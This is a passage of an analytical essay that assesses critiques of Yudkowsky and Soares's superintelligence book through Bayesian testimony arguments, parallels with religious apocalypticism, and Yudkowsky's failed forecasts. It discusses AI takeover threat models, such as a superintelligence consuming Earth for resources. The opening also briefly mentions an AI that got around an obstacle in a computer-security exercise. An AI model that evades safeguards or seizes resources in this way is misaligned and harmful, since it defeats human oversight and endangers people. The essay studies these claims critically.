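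Even a reader who follows every step of an argument sees only the evidence the speaker chose. If someone tosses a coin a hundred times and truthfully reports twenty of the heads, the reports reveal almost nothing about whether the coin is fair, since a fair coin would have produced twenty heads too. MIRI's book and website describe an AI that got around an obstacle in a computer-security exercise. A lay reader can confirm the incident but can't easily find out how many similar exercises ended uneventfully. How much the example shows therefore depends on whether MIRI looked for cases against its view and would have reported them.

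Motives matter for the same reason. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study their better drugs, so the gap does not prove that anyone cheated. Still, a sponsor whose studies almost never reach unfavorable conclusions is like the witness who would say the same thing whether or not it was true.

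Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known rationalist bloggers, defends a more general caution in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He has never heard a coherent argument against the idea that people probably live in a computer simulation, but he has also never met anyone who fully accepts it. He considers this reluctance commendable, because people who cannot reliably tell a sound argument from a clever bad one are safer if they do not act on every argument they fail to refute. So a reader who finds no mistake in the book can reasonably stay near their original estimate, whatever it was, but still has no evidence that superintelligence would be safe.

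### Counting endorsers

The number of people who agree with a speaker can also mislead. If a second witness is as good as the first and reached the same conclusion independently, the odds in the earlier example rise from 4:9 to 16:9, or 64 percent. But Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so the ratio for each of them is 1, and a thousand of them leave the probability at 31 percent. A colleague who adopts only 40 percent of the guru's opinions also adds nothing, if he is equally likely to adopt the true ones and the false ones.

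The value of a second person's agreement with an expert depends on whether that person would have noticed a mistake. Goldman allows the two people to talk. Someone who listens to the expert's reasons, thinks of objections the expert had missed, and finds that those objections fail does add support. An AI researcher who tried to refute Yudkowsky and gave up is therefore better evidence than a large number of people who learned the conclusion from his writings. So it is legitimate to ask how the rationalist community forms its opinions and whether its members feel free to disagree.

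Repeating a remark doesn't add evidence when MIRI's critics do it, either. When Gary Marcus said that the New York Times had likened the book to Scientology, he was repeating one reviewer's joke, which gave readers no further reason to distrust the book.

### Trust with power

This arithmetic doesn't cover what MIRI wants governments to do. Step 5 would put inspectors in data centers and ban some kinds of research, which is a great deal of power to give anyone. Suppose a doctor correctly warns that an epidemic is coming and proposes to close the city. People may accept the forecast completely and still have questions that better epidemiology would not answer, such as whether the doctor is honest, who will decide when the city reopens, and what happens to those who disobey.

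A halt raises the questions of who would judge when alignment had become good enough to resume, and whether they would admit it. Bourgon's statement that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy indicates MIRI's intention, but doesn't guarantee that a halt would end when it should. The character, conduct and motives of the people involved are directly relevant, because the public would be relying on their future behavior rather than on the quality of a proof.

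However, MIRI does not propose to run the inspections itself. Facts about its staff matter more to how much influence they should have over a treaty's terms than to whether there should be a treaty. The companies building these systems also ask the public to trust them with a great deal of power, so their conduct is open to the same kind of scrutiny.

### Three questions for any charge

A reader who meets a charge against MIRI or its supporters can ask:

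1. **Which of the five steps does it touch?** If it gives a reason to think that a step is false, it needs an answer, however rude the critic is.
2. **Does it only remove testimony?** If so, readers who had been relying on that testimony should lower their estimate, though no further than where it would have been without it. Readers who had checked the argument themselves have little to revise.
3. **Does it bear on trust with power?** If so, it matters to how a halt should work and who should run it, even if the first four steps are correct.

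A charge can do more than one of these things. If it were true that nobody near Yudkowsky dared to tell him he was wrong, his friends' agreement would add almost no support to his claims, and he would also be a poor choice to head an inspectorate.

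## The comparison with end-times belief

Some scholars and essayists go further than calling Yudkowsky a prophet. They argue that the case against superintelligence has the same structure as religious beliefs about the end of the world, and they describe that structure, so readers can check the claim.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), the religion scholar Robert Geraci found three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Believers feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. Geraci found the same elements in popular books on robotics and AI. These writers, frustrated by bodies that wear out, look forward to a virtual world where people have moved their minds into machines and need never die.

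*Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) explains that Geraci mainly had in mind the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both want superintelligence to arrive, so his description fits the young Yudkowsky much better than the Yudkowsky who wrote the book. In 1998 Yudkowsky declared that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not humanity: "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them." The literary scholar Lee Konstantinou quotes this in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, a review of the book. A reader who knows about the declaration may suspect that Yudkowsky still holds his earlier faith and has changed only the outcome he predicts.

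Many scholars start from a list of features by the historian Norman Cohn, who studied medieval movements that expected the millennium. CDAMM's *Norman Cohn*, an entry in a scholarly dictionary of such movements, gives the list: believers expect a salvation that is collective, terrestrial (on earth, not in heaven), imminent, total and supernatural. Cohn saw similar fantasies in Nazism and Stalinism, so applying the comparison to people who don't believe in God is not new.

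Four of Cohn's five adjectives fit MIRI's forecast fairly well if read loosely. Everyone dies, it happens on Earth, it may happen soon, and nothing of ordinary life is left. The fifth, "supernatural," does not fit. A bigger problem is that Cohn used "millenarism" as a "convenient label for a particular type of salvationism," and MIRI's forecast, taken by itself, includes no salvation.

### Thelot's six stages

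*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), the Social Science Research Council essay that called superintelligence "quasi-magical," compares warnings about it to older prophecies. Thelot concludes early on that this resemblance makes the warnings "of less concern in the making of policy," and that they are interesting mainly for the old fears they bring to the surface.

The pattern starts with a *soiled state*, in which people are disillusioned with the world. They then hear a *prophecy* of a cataclysm and a call to prepare for it. The *tribulation* follows, a time of war, famine or collapse that usually only the worthy survive. At the stage Thelot calls *existential risk*, humanity's survival is at stake. In the *intervention* that comes next, a divine figure steps in, or in a secular version, scientists might work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. The story ends in *utopia*, which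 rewards the believers.

Thelot then fills in each stage for AI, but draws on people who want different things. The prophecy, that AI will free humans from their mortal bodies, and the utopia both come from the optimists, while the existential risk comes from the pessimists. The combined story fits MIRI less well than it fits the heads of some AI companies, who promise abundance and also warn of catastrophe. Thelot cites an article by Yudkowsky but not the book, so the table below compares each stage with what Yudkowsky and Soares say in the book and on its website.

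| Stage | Thelot's version for AI | What Yudkowsky and Soares say | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | Human bodies are imperfect and human intelligence is under threat | The argument starts from how companies train AI. They call themselves "ardent fans of most technology" | Poorly |
| Prophecy | AI will free people from their bodies | Superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone | As a warning, yes, but the content is the opposite |
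| Tribulation | People lose their jobs and society is upended | A story in the book includes an engineered plague, but they predict only its ending | Poorly; no trial sorts the worthy from the rest |
| Existential risk | A misaligned superintelligence could end humanity | The same | Yes |
| Intervention | A researcher or technologist solves alignment | Governments halt development, because researchers are not close to solving alignment | Partly; the rescuers are diplomats and inspectors |
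| Utopia | Aligned superintelligence brings abundance and digital immortality | Nothing good follows the disaster, but a good future is possible if people avoid it | Disputed |

### Where the likeness is real

Yudkowsky predicts a catastrophe as total as any in Revelation, and he expects it soon. Konstantinou reports that when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Yudkowsky for advice to young listeners, he said, "Don't expect it to be a long life." The warning also comes from a small group that most of the world has ignored, as usually happens with prophets.

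Prophecies are hard to disprove in advance, and critics can object to MIRI's argument on the same ground without comparing it to religion. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique on the EA Forum, argues that if a theory of how training shapes AIs predicts only what future superintelligences will do, and nothing about earlier systems, then nobody can test it until it is too late. This is a criticism of step 2, and MIRI would have to answer it by naming predictions that researchers can check on weaker systems.

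### Who survives, and what comes after

Most end-times beliefs leave somebody alive to enjoy the result. Geraci and Robinson describe an English example, the Panacea Society, whose seventy or so members were mostly well-off single women and widows. They bought houses in Bedford because they believed that the Garden of Eden had been there. The last of them, who died in 2012, expected all of them to live in it forever with Jesus. (In 2018 scholars held a conference on AI and the apocalypse in a tent on the society's lawn.)

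Moravec's forecast also has an elect. People who move into machines early enough may spread to the stars, while those who stay behind on a slow earth risk being consumed for their materials. Thelot ends the essay on this kind of selection, asking who could afford to be saved. That is a good question for anyone selling digital immortality, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill their own supporters along with everyone else, so believing them early gains a person nothing.

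James Hughes examined end-times thinking about technology in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He found that few movements or faiths have foretold an end with no redemption. Even in Ragnarok, the Norse destruction of gods and men, a new earth rises and a few survivors live on it in peace. The idea of an end with nothing after it became popular only in more secular times, and people have feared one such threat after another since the atomic bomb. MIRI's warning resembles these modern fears more than it resembles the Book of Revelation.

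Thelot also writes that in both the Christian and the AI story the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise." Yudkowsky and Soares hold neither view. They want to prevent the cataclysm, and they think it would destroy any chance of paradise.

### An end that people can prevent

MIRI proposes to avert the catastrophe through an international agreement. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI's Aaron Scher presented a sixteen-article draft and compared closing a data center to decommissioning nuclear weapons under the START treaties, with checks that each side is complying. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humanity has managed nuclear weapons for eighty years without the large-scale war that many experts predicted. They write that another eighty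 years before anyone builds superintelligence "might well be enough."

This separates them from religion less clearly than it might seem. Russell Johnson of the University of Chicago Divinity School notes in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* that religious predictions of the end also tend to have an "if" clause, which spares at least the faithful. In the Book of Jonah, the prophet announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, the whole city repents, and God spares everyone.

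The difference is in how the escape works. Nobody could have checked Nineveh's repentance or explained how it saved the city, whereas an inspector can count chips and a critic can argue that counting them would fail. Konstantinou argues that it would, because the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so much more efficient AI must be possible, and someone might one day build a superintelligence in a data center too small for inspectors to find. If so, step 5 would provide less time than MIRI hopes.

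### Physics or magic

The disaster also has an ordinary cause. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that the most likely outcome is an AI that "consumes the Earth for resources" in pursuit of some goal. This outcome is not a punishment and involves no supernatural power.

*Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, from the blog Internet of Bugs, disputes that this is physics. Its argument rests on chaos, in which differences too small to measure grow into enormous ones. Weather is chaotic, which is why nobody can forecast it in detail more than a couple of weeks ahead. Billions of people reacting to an attack and to one another would be even harder to predict. It argues that a superintelligence certain to win would have to foresee all those reactions, and so would have to be exempt from the laws that apply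 to everything else.

This is an argument against step 4, whether or not the word "religion" in the title is fair. It gives a reason to doubt that victory would be certain, but it is weaker against the claim that victory would be likely, because a strong player can adjust to replies it didn't foresee. Armies with much better weapons have usually won without being able to forecast the weather, although the weather has occasionally caused their defeat.

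### The hope for a good superintelligence

Whether MIRI promises a paradise is harder to settle. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity should build superintelligence "someday." They hope humans or their descendants will live alongside "fantastically beautiful and alien new civilizations," and they would find a future locked into present-day values dystopian. Malo Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence people could steer might bring "abundance and flourishing" on a scale that would otherwise be impossible. Yudkowsky has also spoken of a "glorious transhumanist future," in which technology has changed people into something more than human.

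Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, says the authors hide this hope from their readers. That is too strong, since the website states the hope openly. The book also describes a machine mind that could feel joy and marvel at the universe if people carefully crafted it to, a passage Huntington quoted in *Family Medicine* in 2026. Konstantinou says the authors "downplay" the hope, which seems fair. Someone who read only the cover would probably guess that they never want superintelligence.

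Yudkowsky and Soares envision something like a paradise, but as an alternative to disaster, whereas in Revelation the perfect world follows from the disaster. They think a superintelligence built in haste would probably leave behind galaxies that are "empty and lifeless places." The closest religious parallel is what Hughes calls post-millennialism, the belief that people must bring about God's kingdom by their own efforts, which inspired campaigns against slavery and alcohol. Even this parallel is loose, because MIRI offers no assurance that people will succeed.

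People who reject the hope provide another test of whether the forecast depends on it. Torres finds the imagined future repellent but still agrees that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Konstantinou rejects the authors' transhumanism and doubts several of their arguments, but thinks dismissing them would be a mistake. The first four steps do not require a paradise, but the fifth is different because people who long for a good superintelligence may want to end the halt sooner than people who never want one.

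### Farrell's two sects

Konstantinou summarizes a related argument by the science writer Adam Becker, that pessimists and utopians share a faith in the godlike supremacy of AI: "Only the sign is reversed." In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, a 2023 essay for The Economist, the political scientist Henry Farrell describes the two groups as sects in a religious schism, one that worships progress and another, which grew up around Yudkowsky, that is terrified of godlike forces. Farrell traces both to a 1993 essay by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

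Farrell's evidence for a creed is much stronger for the optimists than for the rationalists. The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" by the investor Marc Andreessen uses the words "we believe" 113 times and lists patron saints. For the rationalists, Farrell mostly offers comparisons. Their debates remind him of medieval philosophers arguing about angels, and he likens Roko's basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists. Andreessen had himself called people worried about AI risk a "cult" a few months earlier.

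Farrell mainly complains that the quarrel has pushed practical questions aside. At the British government's AI summit in 2023, extinction and AI's transformative promise filled the main program, while other subjects went to a side event, the AI Fringe. This may well have been a bad use of a summit, but if superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, the organizers had their priorities about right. Settling the complaint therefore requires going back to the five steps.

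Farrell (2025) returned to the subject that June in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of Becker's book. He refers to "Yudkowsky's eschatology," meaning his doctrine of the end times, yet grants that such visions are "not inherently stupid." He cites the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that Calvinists' fear of damnation drove them to work and save, and so helped to create modern capitalism. On this account, strange beliefs can have large effects. Farrell also gives a reason for doubt unrelated to religion. He and several colleagues did not think current methods would soon lead to an AI that improves itself, an objection that affects only how urgent the halt is.

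### Hughes's four biases

Hughes wrote as something of an insider. Cannon (2008), in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, introduced him as a director of the World Transhumanist Association. Hughes thought that people can't avoid end-times thinking when they consider catastrophes, and he wanted them to watch for four errors that come with it: too much optimism, too much pessimism, fatalism (the belief that nothing anyone does will matter), and messianism (the belief that one person or group has a unique part in saving the world).

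MIRI's history includes possible examples of all four. The institute began too optimistic about smarter machines and then became very pessimistic, and Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent is an obvious figure to check for bias. His "death with dignity" post had a fatalist title, though its message was not quite fatalist. The institute also took on a messianic role when it set out, with only a few people, to build the first friendly superintelligence.

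MIRI's present campaign does better by Hughes's standards. He considered dismissing politics and collective action a symptom of bias, and MIRI now focuses on both. He also warned that believers who cast particular scientists or firms as villains may turn to violence, and recommended rules for whole fields of technology instead. MIRI's proposed halt, which would apply to every company and country, is such a rule. The book's website, *If Anyone Builds It*, gives "No" as the short answer to whether the situation is hopeless.

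Hughes wrote that apocalyptic fear has had both good and bad results. Before the year 2000, fear that old software would misread the date led governments and companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new systems. Some people also bought guns and generators. January 1 passed quietly. Many analysts credited the repairs, though others doubted that so much spending had been necessary. After September 11, 2001, by contrast, the US government focused on bioterrorism and gave too little attention to natural epidemics, which were more likely and deadlier. Writing twelve years before Covid-19, Hughes added that people had perhaps not been apocalyptic *enough* about new plagues to make governments prepare.

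### Nuclear war, climate change and the asteroid

Warnings about nuclear war fit most of Thelot's stages. The world is dangerously divided, scientists warn of mass death, crises bring it close, treaties hold it off, and some campaigners look forward to a world without nuclear weapons. Warnings about climate change also fit, with floods and fires as the tribulation and a clean, prosperous economy as the reward. Thelot's example of an intervention is scientists diverting an asteroid. If astronomers found a real asteroid on course for the earth, their announcement would have the form of a prophecy, but that would be a poor reason to leave the threat out of policy.

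The odds form of Bayes' rule from the previous section shows that a warning's resemblance to end-times belief is, by itself, weak evidence against it. Suppose six in ten true warnings of catastrophe resemble end-times belief. In the worst case, where every false warning does too, learning of the resemblance multiplies the odds that a warning is true by 0.6. A reader who had put a danger at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, would lower the odds to 0.6 to 9, which is about 6 percent. The six-in-ten figure is invented, but the resemblance could justify ignoring a warning only if true warnings hardly ever had it. The long list of failed end dates raises a separate question about how often such warnings come true.

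Some of the stages are also more revealing than others. Any warning of a great danger will contain a "prophecy" and an "existential risk," so finding them in MIRI's case is unsurprising. Survival for the chosen and a perfect world afterward are better grounds for suspicion, since believers would like them to be true. MIRI's case doesn't include survival for the chosen. It does include the hope of a perfect world, but the first four steps don't depend on it.

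Hughes acknowledged that people can accept that the four biases exist "without agreeing whether a particular assessment or strategy reflects them," and that a realistic assessment may give reasons for great pessimism. His example was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when apocalyptic anxiety was "entirely warranted." He also distinguished fear of nuclear war, which rests on a real possibility, from fear of a prophesied supernatural event. One has to study the technology to find out whether fear of superintelligence also rests on a real possibility.

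By the first of the three questions for any charge, then, the likeness to end-times belief has no bearing on any of the five steps. The critics who do dispute a step, such as the blogger who wrote about chaos, use arguments that don't depend on comparing AI risk to religion.

The comparison has some force on the second question, whether a charge removes testimony as evidence. If people accepted MIRI's conclusion because they found an old and gripping story in it, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But its resemblance to an end-times story does not show that they accepted it for that reason, so a critic would need other evidence.

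The comparison is strongest on the third question, about trusting people with power. Hughes warned that people who think ordinary politics is too slow for the stakes may accept authoritarian leadership and violence. Yudkowsky and Soares write that saving the human race could justify limited military action against a country that defied a ban, "or even war" if that country escalated. Konstantinou worries that a near-certainty of extinction could justify almost anything, including the most invasive surveillance state ever devised. Yudkowsky and Soares say that monitoring could not last forever and that people will need some other way out, which leaves open who would decide when to take it.

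## The argument from failed predictions

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he began predicting when superintelligence would arrive, and all of the dates he gave have passed. Émile Torres opens the Truthdig essay on the book with this record, charging that Yudkowsky "has been predicting the end of the world for decades." According to Torres, Yudkowsky said in 1996 that the singularity would come in 2021 and soon changed this to 2025. He also predicted that nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, would kill everyone by 2010. A few years later he expected his institute to build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010."

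Old mailing-list archives preserve most of the originals, which make Yudkowsky look better than this summary does in some ways and worse in one.

### The dates in their original form

On 28 November 1996, Yudkowsky e-mailed a stranger who had praised nanotechnology in Fortune magazine and told him that human history would end in less than thirty years. In the message, *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, he assumed that the brain performs 10^17 operations a second and that the computers of the day managed 10^12, so computers had to become 100,000 times faster to match it. At one doubling every eighteen months, that would take about 16.6 doublings, or 25 years, until 2021. Computers would then do the research, and each doubling would take half as long as the one before (eighteen months, then nine, then four and a half). Those intervals add up to three years, after which computing power "goes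 to infinity." He put the date at approximately 2025.

So unless he named 2021 as the year of the singularity somewhere else, Torres's first two dates may both come from this one calculation. Ten days earlier he had announced a longer essay on the subject, but the announcement contains no forecast. He also told the stranger that the argument was "totally implausible" as it stood, because bacteria doubling in a dish do not outweigh the world four days later.

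His next date was much earlier and had a worse basis. In a message of October 1997, he estimated that between 1980 and 1995 the expected date of the singularity had moved from 2035 to 2020, one year earlier for each year that passed. If it kept moving at that rate, the singularity would arrive in about 2008. He called this his "oddest calculating method yet" but found it strangely compelling.

By January 2001, Yudkowsky had other reasons for the 2008 date. He now believed he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers, and he had cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The year 2025 now seemed ridiculously late to him.

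Torres leaves out the most damaging text, an October 2001 message in which Yudkowsky wrote that the years 2005 to 2020 covered "nine-tenths of the probability spectrum" for the singularity. He would extend the range to 2025 if nobody organized a drive for the singularity, but no further, and he called projecting one in 2050 "absurd." He said he was deliberately making a prediction that could be tested: "If I'm wrong, I'm wrong." The prediction failed, since 2025 ended without a superintelligence.

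Yudkowsky still wanted the singularity when he made these predictions, so they were not predictions of doom. Torres's phrase "the end of the world" covers both an event he hoped for and one he feared.

The technology Yudkowsky feared was nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) estimated when various technologies would arrive if work on them continued at the current rate. He gave nanotechnology a 95 percent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012, and then moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier. He expected a war to follow in which most people would probably be casualties, with a "significant probability" that nobody would survive. The year 2010 was therefore his median date for the technology, and Torres's version conflates its arrival with the disaster that might follow. This correction helps Yudkowsky only a little, because nanotechnology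 of that kind had not arrived by 2020 either.

In the same plan, he set a target of finishing an AI between 2005 and 2010, before nanotechnology arrived, but said this was not the most likely date. He expected AI around 2020 if he was not involved. When asked in September 1999 where that figure came from, he answered that it was how long AI researchers would need to "think their way out of a cardboard box if I'm not running things."

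### What he took back

Yudkowsky gave up these forecasts before most of the dates arrived. In a May 2006 message, he wrote that he had learned of research on biases in judgment only in 2003 and "had to throw out all my futurism from previous years." By then he thought building an AI would be easier than getting people to stop predicting when one would arrive.

One bias he described was the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating a detailed story as more probable than a part of it. In an experiment from the early 1980s, some professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension. The second group gave the higher figure, although its story cannot be more probable. Yudkowsky thought Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* contained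 "far, far too many details to be true." His book with Soares seems to apply this lesson at step 4, which deliberately leaves open how a superintelligence would win.

Yudkowsky withdrew his old forecasts in bulk, without going through them one by one. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance and takes AI risk very seriously, objected to this in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He found that Yudkowsky's writing about his early mistakes mostly concerned his failure to see how hard alignment was, and did not address his habit of making dramatic predictions too confidently.

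### A habit of overconfidence?

Garfinkel's essay is the most careful version of the charge. Garfinkel argues that people should not defer to Yudkowsky's estimates more than to those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI for a long time, but does not claim that Yudkowsky is wrong about AI. Garfinkel admits that the examples are cherry-picked and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better.

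The example most relevant to the book comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement," in which a small team with a few deep insights and little computing power would write an AI that could reprogram itself. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data. AI has since developed more as Hanson's side would suggest, using huge amounts of both.

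The plan for enforcing the halt in step 5 depends on data centers too big to hide. It is workable only because Yudkowsky was wrong in 2008 to think that an AI could be built in a basement, since inspectors could never find every basement. Step 1 has changed as well. He used to expect programmers to write an AI and now says that they grow it. He was very sure of the earlier version, although the change does not make the present one false.

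Some readers thought it unfair to bring up what Yudkowsky had written at twenty, which they compared to a dumb high school essay. In later reflections on the post, Garfinkel replied that few people that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organization to deal with it. The prediction was also strikingly similar to the one Yudkowsky makes now. But Garfinkel conceded that the post had done too little to weigh these failed predictions against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insights.

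Another reply was that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, because people with clean records have mostly never made a big claim. This is a good reason to read Yudkowsky but a much weaker reason to adopt his probability estimates, and Garfinkel was right to separate the two. The first person to notice a danger is not necessarily good at estimating its probability, and it matters a great deal whether that probability is 5 percent or 99 percent.

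So the record should lower the weight of his testimony, by the calculation in the section on facts about a speaker. That mainly affects the 99.5 percent he gave Roose and anything he says about timing. When he was wrong about when AI would arrive, he nearly always predicted it too soon. The dates from 1997 to 2001 also look more like one mistake repeated than like several independent ones.

### Two hundred failed apocalypses

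A broader version of the charge rests only on the long list of failed apocalypses that Thelot cites, not on any facts about Yudkowsky. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, the chance that the next prediction comes true after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 2). For the 200 or so entries on the list, that is 1 in 202, or about half a percent.

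The rule is reliable only if the next case resembles the earlier ones in the ways that determine whether a prediction comes true. Most entries on the list came from scripture, visions or the positions of the planets, so they are a poor match for an argument about software. Warnings about new technologies would be a better starting point for a critic, although their record is mixed. The critic's best example is probably nanotechnology. Technically minded people, including Yudkowsky, warned about it and named a mechanism, but the technology did not arrive.

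The comparison also appeared early. In December 1996, only a few weeks after Yudkowsky began writing publicly about the singularity, a member of his mailing list warned that the idea could lead to "cultishness, and passivity." Yudkowsky replied that he had not taken it from "the tradition of the Apocalypse" but from his own experience of dealing with people both smarter and less smart than himself. He conceded that he might be mistaken, then added, "if I say you're wrong, you're almost certainly wrong." Nobody else could inspect that experience, so readers had to trust his account, and a record of failed predictions would count heavily against an argument that relied on that trust. The five steps depend less on such trust.

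The Guardian's reviewer pointed out that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers had good reason to ignore the boy, but a wolf did eventually come.

### Forecasts that nobody survives to score

A tally of extinction forecasts has a further problem, which is that only survivors can keep it. Imagine a hundred planets that each receive one warning of extinction, and suppose that thirty of the warnings are correct. Historians on the other seventy planets will all report that such warnings have a perfect record of failure. They would report the same if only one warning in a hundred had been correct. (Their survival may still tell them something, since survivors are more common where the danger is low. Philosophers disagree about how to count this.)

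The bias is a weaker defense of MIRI than its supporters might like. Most of the religious predictions on the list involved events that people would have survived, such as the return of Christ, so somebody would have noticed if one had come true. The bias doesn't explain away Yudkowsky's own early dates either. If a friendly superintelligence had arrived in 2008, people would have been alive to notice it.

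The book's central claim is about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence. Nobody has built one and observed what it does, so the years that have passed without a catastrophe neither refute the claim nor support it. Similarly, if someone says that a bridge will collapse under the first forty-ton truck, years in which only cars cross it don't show whether that person is right.

It is reasonable to be suspicious of a claim that no event could count against, and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes this objection to MIRI's prediction in full. Some events could count against the prediction, however. A superintelligence that left people alive would refute it. Before then, researchers might learn to read and set the goals of weaker systems, or find that those goals stay close to the intended ones as the systems become more capable. MIRI could respond to each result that weaker systems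 are a poor guide to stronger ones. It might be correct, but if it gave that answer to every reassuring result while citing every alarming one, the suspicion would be justified.

### The wager on the Mathematical Olympiad

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects AI to change the world more gradually than Yudkowsky does, had trouble finding something the two could bet on. He proposed a bet that put a 25 percent chance on the economy growing by more than 10 percent a year for four years in a row before 2045. Yudkowsky would have won only when the end of the world looked too close for four such years to happen first, which Christiano admitted was "kind of unsatisfying."

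Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one smaller question on which they disagreed. In November 2021 they discussed whether, by 2025, an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives Christiano's probability as under 8 percent and Yudkowsky's as over 16 percent, and later treats Yudkowsky's as exactly 16 percent.

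Yudkowsky and Christiano staked what Christiano called "epistemic credit" rather than money. The scoring works like the odds form of Bayes' rule. If an AI won gold, an observer who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had (16 ÷ 8). If no AI won, Christiano would gain by a factor of only about 1.1 (92 ÷ 84), because both had expected that outcome.

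In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced experimental models that had solved five of the six Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky came out ahead of Christiano, although they had been vague about the terms. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano, on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, preferred to count only an AI built before the contest.

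Yudkowsky deserves some credit for the win, but not much. He also thought a gold medal unlikely, though less so than Christiano did. One commenter at the time believed that most people working in deep learning would have put the chance above 16 percent. Christiano wrote that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully and that it would be reasonable not to change one's views much based on the result. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems that AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Christiano had given an AI less chance of solving the hardest problem than of winning gold, at under 4 percent.

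By the same scoring, Yudkowsky lost more on his October 2001 forecast than he gained on the Olympiad. He had put the chance of no singularity by the end of 2020 at 10% at most. Someone who had put it at 50% would have gained on him by a factor of at least five.

### *When Prophecy Fails*

People who think that believers ignore such misses often cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their hired observers secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman from the Chicago area who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and rescue by flying saucers. According to the book, when neither came, members who had waited together became more committed and began looking for converts, which they had hardly done before. Festinger used the case as a prominent example of his theory of cognitive dissonance, which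 holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with what they know or have done, and try to reduce that discomfort.

In 2025 Thomas Kelly published a critique in the *Journal of the History of the Behavioral Sciences*, using newly unsealed papers from the study. Kelly found that the group had been seeking converts well before the date, and that after the failure Martin recanted and the group soon broke up. The researchers had also interfered with the group they were observing. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority, and the team fabricated psychic messages. Other believers may well double down after a failed prophecy, but this study, the most famous example, is no longer evidence that they do.

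Yudkowsky's record would fit the pattern poorly even if the study were sound. A prophet who doubles down keeps or postpones the prophecy after its date has passed. Yudkowsky moved his date earlier, from 2025 to 2008, while both years were still in the future, and he had dropped it by 2006. He also reversed his view of what superintelligence would do to people, a view central to his early faith.

Yudkowsky did keep expecting that some new technology would soon put everyone's survival at stake. A critic can fairly ask whether he would feel this way about whatever powerful technology came next. His and Soares's enthusiasm for most other technology is some evidence that he would not.

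## The cult charge and the conduct of the rationalist community

People who call MIRI a cult are usually thinking of the rationalist community around it. Unlike the comparison with Revelation, this charge is about conduct, so court papers and former members' accounts can partly confirm or refute it. Authorities have linked one splinter group to six deaths, and former members of other groups describe lasting harm. It is less clear how much of this has to do with MIRI.

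### Who makes the charge

James Ball, who reviewed the book for The Spectator in October 2025, connected Yudkowsky with two scandals through his fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. The story, published in installments between 2010 and 2015, makes Harry a young scientific prodigy. According to Ball, it "inspired" Caroline Ellison, who ran the trading firm behind Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency collapse. He says it also inspired the activist known as Ziz, whose followers are accused of several murders.

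Ball cites no passage that recommends fraud or murder, and no job, grant or meeting that ties either woman to MIRI. Any story with enough readers will have some criminals among them. His review also makes objections that don't depend on the two women. He thinks the book explains current AI models well but skips over why safeguards would inevitably fail and why people would necessarily die, which is an objection to steps 2 to 4. He also thinks the plan for enforcing a halt (step 5) could easily start a nuclear war.

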